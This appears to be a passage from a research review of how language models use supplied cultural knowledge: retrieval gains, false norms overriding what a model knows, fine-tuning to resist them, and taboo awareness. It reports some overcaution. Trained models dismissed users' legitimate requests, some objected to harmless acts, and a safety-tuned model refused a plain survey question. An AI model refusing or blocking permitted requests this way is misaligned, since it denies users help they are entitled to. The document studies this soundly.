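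If *u* and *h* stay the same, each additional point of baseline accuracy lowers the gain by *u* + *h* points. A larger model with a higher baseline can therefore gain more only if it uses the text better or loses fewer right answers. The gain becomes negative once *a* exceeds *u* ÷ (*u* + *h*). If uptake (*u*) is 50% and 10% of right answers are spoiled (*h*), the gain is negative above a baseline of 83%, which is about where the largest models in RAVENEA started.

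Experiments can test how *u* and *h* change with model size, but not the formula itself, which is true by definition. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured *u* and *h* on general-knowledge questions, giving each model a passage that contained the answer. The table shows the formula applied to Pandey's results for three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Baseline | Uptake | Spoiled | Points gained |
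|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 10.0% | 57.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6% | 12.8% | 45.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | 14.6% | 41.6% | 4.2 |

Both rates improved with size, but the gain hardly changed because larger models also had more right answers to lose. A model with 0.36 billion weights corrected none of its errors.

The uptake figures are surprisingly low. On LatamQA, retrieval corrected 83% of the errors of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, but a model of the same size corrected only 13% in Pandey's test. One reason is that Pandey gave no answer options and required an exact match with the answer key. The passages may also have been less useful than they seem, because many may have contained the right name or date by coincidence, without answering the question. They came from a 2% sample of English Wikipedia, where 76% of the questions had a passage containing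 the answer's wording, yet the best search found such a passage among its top five results for only 16% of questions. However, Pandey found that excluding the lowest-scoring 15% of passages made little difference.

Anugraha and colleagues measured the same two rates on questions about cultural pictures and found that larger models were less likely to correct their errors. This appears to contradict the assumption that uptake rises with size, but the questions a larger model initially gets wrong are probably harder ones, including some with unclear pictures or wrong answer keys. A fair comparison would use only questions that both the small and the large model initially got wrong.

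A good test would use at least four sizes of one model family and record every answer with no added text, with a correct text, and with an irrelevant text of the same length. It should also repeat the questions with no added text, because a model that guesses will change many answers anyway. With four options, random guessing produces an apparent uptake of 25% and spoils 75% of right answers, so accuracy does not change. CultureForest already does much of this, since it supplies the norms for every question and tests several sizes of Qwen3.5. Publishing the results for each question would let others calculate uptake and the share of right answers spoiled.

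### What size does without supplied knowledge

Size also affects baseline accuracy, though not equally in every language. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested 14 models with 0.27 to 35 billion weights on matching short stories to proverbs, without giving them explanations of the proverbs. In one Japanese item, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the right proverb is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." The table shows accuracy in percent for two families. Guessing would score 20% in English, which uses a separate test with five options, and 25% in the other languages.

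| Model | English | Arabic | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18.4 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.0 | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.3 | 65.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0 | 70.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 57.4 | 44.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77.8 | 58.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.8 | 65.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82.5 | 66.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.0 | 67.4 | 30.7 |

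In Arabic, Qwen 3 scored 21 points higher with 8 billion weights than with 1.7 billion, but only 2 points higher with 32 billion than with 8 billion. Training made a large difference between models of the same size. Aya Expanse 8B scored 53.5%, compared with 44.4% for Aya 8B, an older multilingual model from the same developer.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom call the effect of size in Amharic negligible, which is true of Qwen 3 but not of Gemma 3. Gemma 3 improved by 17 points with size, too much to be noise on 716 questions, though its largest model still got most of them wrong. The Amharic test is also less reliable than the others, because the automatic quality check flagged more than a third of its questions.

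According to the formula, supplied knowledge could raise accuracy far more in Amharic than in Arabic, even in models with around 30 billion weights. But a model that can barely read the question may not be able to use an explanation in Amharic either. An explanation in English might work better, though the model would still have to understand the story.

### Frontier models

These findings are hard to extend to the most capable commercial models because their developers rarely publish model sizes. Researchers can compare more and less capable models, but they can't isolate the effect of size.

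CultureForest provides the best evidence that such models still benefit. Without supplied norms, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 51% to 53% of the questions correctly when they had to judge all four responses. Supplying the norms improved the top models' scores by fairly similar amounts and didn't change their ranking. In the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the three models scored 92% to 96% without the norms, so supplying them could have added at most about 8 points. How much a model seems to need cultural knowledge could therefore depend heavily on the form of the question.

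Retrieval gives less encouraging results. *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions in several languages, gave several models the same web search system and found limited gains that varied between cultures. The researchers attribute this partly to search engines indexing local sources poorly and partly to models failing to relate the search results to the question. They left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because they couldn't connect it to the search system.

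Frontier models still make cultural errors that supplied knowledge might correct. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026), native speakers graded answers to 103 prompts in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. They deducted points for errors, so scores could be negative. On the cultural prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 67% of the available points for Egypt and 17% for Iraq, while Meta's Muse Spark earned 64% and −23%.

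These scores can't serve as baselines for the formula. The prompt writers discarded or revised any prompt that a model answered perfectly in a trial, so the models fail more often on this test than they would on ordinary questions. The Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, which could explain part of the gap between the countries. Abdoli and colleagues, who work for a company that supplies expert-written data, did not test whether giving the models the missing knowledge improved their answers.

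## What happens when the supplied knowledge is wrong?

The supplied text discussed so far was mostly correct or at worst irrelevant, but databases and web pages also contain false statements about customs, and a model given one usually repeats it. In CultureLens, adding one false sentence cut the share of suitable advice from 58–75% to 16–43%, depending on the model. Adding a true sentence instead raised it to at least 92%.

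### One sentence, true or false

Arif and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to turn norms from the Cultural Atlas into 9,261 scenarios. For each scenario, the model also wrote a contradictory norm, a false statement that supports the opposite behaviour. People in Indonesia usually open gifts later, so the contradictory norm for the birthday present scenario is that they open them immediately.

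The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B under eight conditions. One prompt gave only the scenario, and six added the country, an abstract value or the true norm, alone or in combination. The eighth added the country and the contradictory norm. The table shows the percentage of the models' free-form advice that fitted the documented norm. It omits the conditions that included an abstract value, which covered only 3,495 scenarios.

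| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Compared with giving the models only the country, adding the true norm removed 81% or 82% of each model's errors. With a contradictory norm, all three models made more errors than they did with no information about the country. When the task was instead to choose between two options, they chose correctly in 29% to 44% of cases, which is worse than guessing. The contradictory norm lowered the share of suitable advice in all 75 countries, and the models followed it most for the countries they had the least knowledge of.

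Results for individual scenarios show that Llama and Gemma distinguished little between true and false norms. Uptake of the true norm was 85% in each model. The contradictory norm made 74% of Llama's suitable answers and 77% of Gemma's unsuitable, but only 49% of Qwen's.

The two language models that judged the advice did not see the prompt's claims. Their verdicts matched human annotators' about 86% of the time, and the models were stricter in most of the disagreements, so the scoring can't explain drops of 32 to 47 points.

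A better objection is that following the false norm is sometimes reasonable. The prompt states the norm as fact, so a cooperative reader could take it as a condition of the scenario, and Qwen often seemed to do so. In 12 of 15 sampled answers that followed a contradictory norm, Qwen attributed the norm to the prompt. In one answer about Egypt, it wrote that the prompt "explicitly overrides" the usual custom.

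When the prompt named only the country, Llama correctly advised that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt also included the contradictory norm, it wrote that declining is impolite there. In some cases it also invented reasons, for instance that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because it is considered unclean. At least 93% of each model's answers presented the advice as the custom of the named country, so a user would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

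### How a false norm overrides knowledge

Arif and colleagues next looked inside the models to find out why a correct answer disappears. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw on information from earlier ones. The researchers blocked attention from the answer to the norm, so the norm stayed in the prompt but the model could not draw on it directly while writing.

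On a sample of 400 scenarios, blocking the supplied norm raised the share of suitable advice from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma. The higher figures are within 2 points of the models' scores on the same scenarios with no norm in the prompt. Blocking the country's name or an equally long piece of the scenario had little effect.

The next table splits the sample by whether the model gave suitable advice when told only the country. It shows the percentage of cases in which the model resisted the contradictory norm, meaning its advice still fitted the true norm.

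| Advice from the country alone | Attention to the norm | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | allowed | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Suitable | blocked | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Unsuitable | allowed | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Unsuitable | blocked | 13.9 | 25.8 |

Blocking removes the false text but adds no information, so the model gives the advice it would have given if told only the country. Blocking therefore restores the right answer mostly in cases the model could already answer correctly. Most of Qwen's layers don't allow this kind of blocking, so Arif and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the norm with an average taken from the scenario text. The share of suitable advice rose from 53% to 93% in cases Qwen could already answer correctly and did not rise in the others.

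Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm overrides the model's knowledge without removing it. Part of this result follows from the design, because a prompt can't change the weights that store the model's knowledge, and blocking the norm almost recreates the prompt they used to sort the scenarios. But the experiment also shows that the false norm hardly affects how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The norm influences the answer mainly through a direct route, and blocking that route is enough to restore the original advice.

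The models also seem to do little checking as they process a norm. Blocking the norm in 4 of Llama's 32 layers had 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in 6 of Gemma's 48 layers had 86%. True and false norms took effect at about the same depth.

Whether a model will resist wrong knowledge is largely settled before it writes the first word. Arif and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the model's internal numbers at that point. Given one case where the model resisted and one where it did not, the predictor correctly identified the one where it resisted 79% of the time for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 92% for Qwen. A predictor trained only on the words of the prompt did so 65% to 68% of the time.

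The researchers also measured whether the models' internal numbers reflect a clash between the supplied norm and the country. This signal predicted whether a model would resist a wrong norm only slightly better than chance in Llama and Gemma (about 58% against 50%), but reached 73% in Qwen. Qwen may therefore partly check whether a norm fits the country, which Llama and Gemma mostly don't do.

### A cited guide and a user's doubt

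How the prompt presents a false norm strongly affects how often models resist it. Arif and colleagues kept the wording of each contradictory norm but attributed it to a guide to local customs, attributed it to hearsay, placed it before the mention of the country, or added a sentence in which the user doubts it. The table shows how often the models resisted the norm, in percent. For comparison, the last column gives the share of advice that was suitable when the prompt contained no norm.

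| Model | Guide | Plain statement | Hearsay | Before the country | User's doubt | No norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.5 | 18.0 | 30.5 | 38.8 | 43.2 | 58.8 |
| Gemma | 7.5 | 15.2 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 59.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen | 5.0 | 48.0 | 86.0 | 80.5 | 91.0 | about 75 |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the false norm came with a source. This is a problem for retrieval, because retrieved passages often come with a title or the name of a website. The effect of order is more encouraging, because many retrieval systems put the user's question, which may name the country, after the passages.

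Naming the country in the prompt made two of the models less likely to resist contradictory norms. Llama resisted 28% of them when the prompt didn't name a country and 18% when it did. Gemma dropped from 26% to 17%, and Qwen stayed at about 44%. The country's name seems to have made the norms more believable. It should have increased resistance if the models were checking the norms against what they had learned in training about the country. Naming the country also made the prompt longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

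Arif and colleagues tested these presentations only on false norms. When the user doubted a false norm, Qwen gave suitable advice more often than when the prompt contained no norm, probably because the doubt served as a hint. If someone doubts that hosts open gifts immediately, the obvious alternative is that they wait. The same doubt about a true norm could push a model towards the wrong answer, so a developer who added "I am not sure this is right" to every retrieved passage might lose much of the benefit of the correct ones.

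### Training a model to resist

Arif and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning models on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries. They trained one version of each model only on prompts that named the country, and another also on prompts with values, true norms and contradictory norms. When a prompt included a contradictory norm, the target answer corrected it before giving advice. The table shows the percentage of advice that was suitable on new scenarios from the same countries.

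| Model | Training | Country alone | With true norm | With contradictory norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama | country only | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama | contradictory norms added | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | none | 63.9 | 93.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemma | country only | 73.9 | 99.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | contradictory norms added | 71.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen | none | 73.7 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
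| Qwen | country only | 78.2 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | contradictory norms added | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

Plain fine-tuning improved the models' advice when they were given only the country, but made them even more likely to follow a false norm. Adding contradictory examples to the training raised resistance to false norms to between 85% and 93%, including on eight countries left out of training. However, the models scored 5 to 7 points lower when the norm was true, because they now rejected some correct statements.

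These results may not carry over to the mistakes in real sources. After this training, Llama resisted 85% of contradictory norms, but it gave suitable advice in only 70% of cases when it was given the country alone. Recognising a false statement is easier than recalling the custom unaided, which could explain part of the difference.

More worryingly, Llama still resisted 80% of contradictory norms and followed 80% of true ones in a further test where the prompt named no country. Naming the country added only about 5 points to its resistance. A statement about when to open gifts may be true in one country and false in another, so a model that doesn't know the country shouldn't be able to sort true from false this well. Llama may have learned clues in the wording, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced every contradictory norm by reversing a true one. It may also have learned which kinds of behaviour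 the Cultural Atlas usually describes. An outdated custom, or one from a neighbouring country, might contain neither kind of clue.

### Would more knowledge help?

Arif and colleagues conclude from their internal experiments that more cultural knowledge would not correct the failure, and that models must instead learn to weigh the information in the prompt. But they found that the best predictor of whether a model resists a contradictory norm is whether it gives suitable advice when given only the country. Before any fine-tuning, Llama resisted 26% of contradictory norms in scenarios where it gave suitable advice from the country alone, and 6.5% in the others. The figures were 24% and 6% for Gemma, and 52% and 19% for Qwen. After adjusting for other differences between scenarios, the odds of resisting were 3.2 to 3.5 times as high when the model gave suitable advice from the country alone.

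The two findings are compatible, because tripling small odds still leaves them small. If Llama knew the right custom in every scenario and resisted as often as it now does where it knows, its resistance would rise from 18% to 26%. Gemma's would rise from 17% to 24% and Qwen's from 44% to 52%. More knowledge would help somewhat, but Llama and Gemma would still give in to the false norm about three times in four. These estimates may overstate the benefit of knowledge, since the false norms may be less plausible in the scenarios that models already get right.

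Plain fine-tuning can't isolate the effect of knowledge. The models learned more about the countries and resisted false norms less, which seems to support the stronger claim that knowledge doesn't help. But their compliance with true norms also rose to almost 100%, so the training evidently changed how much they relied on the prompt as well as what they knew.

A model's own cultural knowledge matters much more once the model stops following false norms in the prompt. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false norm, Llama and Gemma gave suitable advice in more than 85% of the scenarios where they had known the correct norm and at most 26% of the others. A developer who wants reliable answers therefore has to improve both the model's cultural knowledge and its resistance to false norms.

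### Errors that models miss when asked to check

CultureLens covers only three fairly small models and never asks them whether the stated norm is true. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models from seven developers directly whether statements about customs were accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the inaccurate statements, based on 3,323 norms, and later judged the models' replies. A reply counted as harmful if the model accepted an inaccurate statement or gave further wrong guidance while correcting it.

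The share of harmful replies ranged from 29% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 51% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding one model that mostly refused the task. It was 32% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33% for GPT-5.4.

Models gave harmful replies 2% to 17% of the time when the supplied statement wrongly presented a local custom as binding on everyone, but 41% to 71% of the time when it attributed the custom to another country in the same region. The second kind of error is also plausible and could easily appear on a carelessly written website.

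The figures for neighbouring countries are probably too high, because neighbours share customs. For example, one norm labelled Chinese in the test is that people should not stick chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. If GPT-5.5 moved that norm to Japan, a model that agreed would be right, since people there avoid it too. Liang and colleagues had two other models judge a sample of the replies, and the ranking hardly changed, but that check doesn't show whether the statements were false.

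The overall rates also include a third kind of statement, which presents a universal rule, such as the ban on torture, as the custom of one place. Models did worst on these, giving harmful replies 44% to 87% of the time. Agreeing with such a statement is a different kind of mistake, because the rule does apply in the country named.

Earlier work found similar problems in programs that use web pages on a person's behalf. For *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) wrote artificial shopping and forum pages that went against local norms. One request was to find a present for a friend in China who had just had a baby, and the shop displayed only loudly ticking clocks. Giving a clock there is considered bad luck because it recalls a phrase about seeing someone off at the end of their life. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, relied on the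 unsuitable content more than 40% of the time. The pages offered no suitable alternative, so the right response was to stop or look elsewhere.

### How often real sources are wrong

The practical danger depends on how many false statements a model is given, which researchers have rarely measured. Annotators could trace 93% to 94% of sampled CultureBank entries online and considered about 85% informative. Shi and colleagues did not ask them to check whether the entries were true, because the entries are self-reported and often too nuanced to verify. Processing can also introduce errors. The model that extracted details from TikTok comments, such as who does what and where, was right 82% of the time.

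*Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024) compares four databases. Crowd workers rated 300 statements from each on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means unclear. The ratings include cultural relevance, which measures whether a statement plausibly describes a culture, and avoidance of stereotypes, for which a higher score is better.

| Database | Statements | Cultural relevance | Avoiding stereotypes |
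|---|---|---|---|
| StereoKG | 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quasimodo | 131,000 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| Candle | 60,000 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| Mango | 167,000 | 1.53 | 1.61 |

Mango, the study's own database, scored best. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote all of Mango's statements, so nobody can trace them to a source. Language models are good at writing plausible sentences, and the raters may have been able to judge little beyond plausibility. About a fifth of them said they were unfamiliar with the cultures, and agreement between raters was low (about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). The researchers advise against using Mango in real products.

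Even so, an imperfect database can help. In one dialogue, an American visitor in Tokyo leaves 10,000 yen for a bill of 8,000. On its own, GPT-3.5 wrote a reply in which his Japanese friend thanked him for the generous tip. When given a statement from Mango about tipping in Japan, it had the friend tell him that 8,000 was enough. Raters preferred the replies written with Mango's statements for all three models tested, though the test included only situations for which the database had something relevant.

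The results from CultureLens allow a rough estimate of how many errors a database can contain before it does more harm than good. Let *T* be accuracy with a true norm, *F* accuracy with a false one, and *C* accuracy with the country alone. The database lowers average accuracy once the share of false norms exceeds

*(T − C) ÷ (T − F)*

This is 46% for Llama, 39% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. If one norm in ten were false, the database would still add 27, 22 and 16 points. By this standard, CultureBank may well be accurate enough to help, but StereoKG may not be, because its average ratings are worse than "unclear".

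The threshold is lower for models that are more accurate without supplied norms. A model that scored 90% when given only the country, 97% with a true norm and 40% with a false one would break even when about 12% of the norms were false. Citing a source for each norm would also lower the threshold if it made false norms as persuasive as the guide did in CultureLens. The estimate also assumes that every norm is relevant to the question, but most searches also return irrelevant ones.

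Average accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. When the models were given only the country, many of their unsuitable answers just left out the custom or offered it as one option. Given a false norm, they usually recommended the opposite of the custom. For someone about to meet their partner's family, vague advice is clearly better than confident but wrong advice.

Comparable audits of web pages are hard to find. The best indirect evidence is the Google study in which web search made Gemini much more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype. Supplied knowledge can also be wrong because it is out of date. The TikTok comments in CultureBank date from 2019 to 2023. Shi and colleagues recommend recording dates because customs change, but they don't estimate how many entries are already outdated.

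### When the user is right

A model can also reject a user's accurate description of a custom. Arif and colleagues found that when a prompt stated a true norm without naming the country, and the norm differed from the model's usual advice, the models failed to follow it in about a third of cases outside the main English-speaking countries. For example, Gemma rejected the statement that most people point to things with their chin, but accepted it once the prompt mentioned Samoa. Naming the country raised compliance with such norms from 61–67% to 88–92%.

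Naming the country doesn't make a description clearly true or false if the custom is unusual there. An Indonesian family may well open presents as soon as they receive them, but CultureLens would count that description as false. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 cultural tests and criticised them for overlooking such variation and treating a few annotators as representative of everyone. The paper recommends recording disagreement as part of the data.

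Norms also differ in how strictly people apply them. In selecting norms from the Cultural Atlas, *CultureForest* distinguishes those that people may sometimes break from those they may not. For example, people in China customarily eat with chopsticks, but using a fork in a steakhouse can be fine. Some of the contradictory norms in CultureLens could therefore be true in certain settings, where a model would be right to follow them.

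Training a model to resist false norms makes it more likely to dismiss such a user. The closest test of this involves personal requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on in a country where people usually take them off. Llama recommended following the request in 75% of cases before training and 26% after training with contradictory norms. Gemma fell from 84% to 36% and Qwen from 84% to 21%. The models had apparently learned to treat any departure from the usual custom as an error.

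Arif and colleagues fixed this in Llama by adding 4,491 requests to the training data. Llama then followed every test request, although these closely resembled the training requests. Its resistance to contradictory norms fell by about 3 points when the prompt named the country and by about 13 points, from 80% to 67%, when the prompt did not.

A request is still easier to recognise than a claim about a local custom. "In my family we open gifts immediately" may be true even if most Indonesians wait, whereas "Indonesians open gifts immediately" contradicts the Atlas. A model would have to notice how many people the claim is about, and CultureLens doesn't test whether training can teach this. In 99% of its answers, the retrained Llama recommended what the person had asked for and also mentioned that the usual custom was different, which seems a sensible way to respond.

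## Do models act on the cultural knowledge they have?

A model can learn a custom correctly and still give advice that ignores it. When the prompt stated the relevant value, the CultureLens models picked the documented behaviour from two options in 82% to 94% of cases. But Arif and colleagues found that the same models often failed to suggest that behaviour when they gave advice without set options. A wrong answer can have at least three causes, and supplying knowledge helps with some more than others.

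A model may fail because its weights lack the relevant fact, as probably happened when GPT-4 invented a basketball player for Azerbaijan. Recent models still have such gaps. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four frontier models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The estimates severely understated how much societies differ, and for many scenarios they only weakly indicated which societies found the behaviour more acceptable. The obvious remedy for such gaps is to supply the missing information.

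A model may have learned a cultural fact but not use it when answering an ordinary request. In China, "wearing a green hat" means having an unfaithful partner, so a green hat is a bad present for a man. A model may say so when asked directly, yet still help a user choose a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of requests like these. An explanation in the prompt can correct the failure, which may partly explain why explanations helped so much in SAGE. But a person or program must first recognise that the request involves a taboo. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives the example of a request for sunscreen advice, where expectations about clothing may also matter. The model in the example recommended suitable clothing once it was given the norm, but a search for "sunscreen"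 might not find that norm.

Finally, the fact may come up and still not shape the answer. One version of Tulu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused to say, as a Qatari, whether it would support a woman becoming president or prime minister. When asked how an average Qatari would respond, it chose 2 on a four-point scale, almost exactly the survey average. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, report many such cases. Injection can do little here, because the model already has the answer. (The false norms in CultureLens also stopped models from using what they knew, though by a different route.)

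### Inferring the user's country

Units of measurement are a fairly clean test of whether a model uses what it can infer about a user. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses 3,672 generated English conversations that end with a question about a picture, such as what temperature is shown on a thermometer with both Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Each conversation has several versions, with up to two clues to the user's country, such as a phone number in the French format or the name of a French shop. In one task, the model names the country. In the other, it answers the question, and the answer counts as correct if the unit suits that country, regardless of the number.

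The models tested were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best model in each family correctly named the country about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two. Accuracy on units started at roughly 30% to 60% with no clues and rose much more slowly as clues were added. The prompt had already told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, so a missing instruction can't explain the gap.

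A chatbot that always used metric units, and US dollars for prices, would be right in 74% of the conversations, because eight of the ten countries use metric units throughout. Without clues, the models did worse than this. People who played the chatbot chose the right unit 91% of the time, but this figure excludes annotators who mostly answered wrongly.

The study used separate prompts for naming the country and reading the thermometer, so a model that can name the country when asked may not infer it when reading the thermometer. The results therefore don't establish that models infer the country and then fail to apply it, as the study's title suggests. When users stated their country, as in "I am from France", the gap narrowed in every model family except Llama. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that models don't infer the country unless asked. Llama also had trouble choosing the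 right unit when told the country.

The models chose units better, without being given any new facts, when they could reason before answering, and better still when they were told to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the best models were at least as accurate at choosing units as at naming the user's country. Accuracy on units can be higher because a model that mistakes a French user for a Belgian one will still answer in Celsius and euros.

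Small models benefited less, and they explicitly linked the user's country to the unit less often in their reasoning. In an automatic count, Qwen3-VL-32B made this link in 97% of its reasoning, compared with 71% for the 8-billion-weight version. In the Gemma 4 family, the share rose from 3% in the smallest model to 93% in the 31-billion-weight model.

A model can change its answer without adapting to the user. In one experiment, Gemini described the time on a clock as morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night. A single clue changed one of its answers from evening to night for nine of the ten countries, so Gemini was reacting to the clue rather than to any difference between the cultures.

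### When a model settles on a culture

Models may be slow to identify the right culture even when the question names the country. A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each revising the numbers it receives from the one before. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model, the decoder, to describe in a sentence what those numbers represent at each layer.

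In one example, Llama answers a question about popular snacks in South Korean shopping malls. At layer 8, the decoder's description mentions a snack but no country. It refers to snacks in Japan from layer 10 to layer 14, Korean snacks at layer 18, and *hotteok*, the filled pancake that Llama gives as its answer, at layer 22. All three models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion weights, first processed the subject of the question, then settled on a culture, and then chose an answer.

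The table shows the average layer at which the right culture first appeared for questions from BLEnD. The models have different numbers of layers, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

| Country | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| United States | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Spain | 13.9 | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
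| Indonesia | 15.6 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| Greece | 15.8 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Iran | 16.5 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the delay to models representing cultures unevenly. Early layers seem to activate a broad set of associations, which later layers narrow down. Training text probably gives a model many strong associations with China, so the narrowing is quick. For Algeria, associations with better-documented places may interfere. Before Llama settled on Algeria, the descriptions often mentioned North Africa, France or Morocco, but they most often mentioned Japan, which was Llama's default for every country.

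Because Llama settles late on questions about Algeria, it has about 10 layers left to find an answer, compared with 19 for China. This might explain why some stored facts never appear in its answers, but Yu and colleagues didn't test whether Llama was more likely to answer wrongly when it settled late.

The decoder may also account for part of the delay, since it is a language model too and may be worse at naming Algeria than China. When it decoded Ministral, its most common wrong answer was Inuit for nine of the ten countries. Ministral is unlikely to be using Inuit culture to answer questions about Spain, so the decoder probably guesses when the numbers contain little information.

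### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

CulShield, the test that He and colleagues built, covers 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Its direct questions ask whether something is acceptable. Its trap requests ask for help with something that would break a taboo, without mentioning the taboo. A third set of questions tests whether models object unnecessarily when the same behaviour is moved to a country where it is harmless, for example when someone gives a green hat to a Saudi man. GPT-4o judged the replies to the trap requests.

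The table shows the results in English, as percentages. The two DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

| Model | Direct questions right | Unsafe replies to traps | Objections to harmless acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 76.6 | 81.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3 | 67.0 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.1 | 71.4 | 19.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 75.4 | 84.5 | 22.7 |
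| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 | 87.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 70.7 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9 | 69.4 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 65.1 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.2 | 82.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 63.2 | 75.6 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 57.4 | 77.6 | 36.3 |
| PolyLM-13B | 45.3 | 92.2 | 41.7 |

Knowing more taboos did not reliably make a model safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best at telling taboos from harmless acts, but it gave more unsafe replies than any model except PolyLM. In the Qwen family, going from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy on direct questions by 6 to 8 points but reduced unsafe replies by only 2 to 3 points. Reasoning reduced unsafe replies by about 6 points at both sizes, so general reasoning is at best a partial remedy.

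He and colleagues also compared the two kinds of question for each taboo. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised but failed to act on 68% of the taboos, and Qwen3-8B on 63%. These figures probably overstate the gap. They imply that GPT-4o-mini recognised 95% of the taboos, although it got only 76% of the direct questions right. Each taboo has more than three direct questions on average, and a single right answer may have counted as recognition. Someone guessing on three yes/no questions would get at least one right 88% of the time.

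The trap scores are also higher than they would be for ordinary requests, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves. Annotators deleted any trap that failed to make a model break the taboo, and a reply counted as unsafe if it avoided the request without identifying the problem. The traps could also include fiction that seems harmless, since GPT-4o wrote them from examples such as a request for a short story about two people smoking together in a Spanish café.

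### Putting the taboo in the response

He and colleagues then trained models to bring up taboos unprompted. Each training example pairs an ordinary request, such as the one for a green hat, with a reply that declines, explains the taboo and suggests a different gift. The taboo appears only in the reply. People about to break a taboo by accident won't mention it, so training on prompts that state it would mostly teach a model to use supplied text. Fine-tuning also calculates its loss on the reply, so the model learns to state the taboo itself.

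Training on only these examples cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe replies from 67.5% to 22.0%, but its accuracy on direct questions fell from 75.6% to 69.0%. He and colleagues conclude that the model had become too sensitive, reacting to suspicious words without considering the country. For instance, it might have advised against the green hat in Saudi Arabia too. They don't report a separate score for harmless acts after training, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

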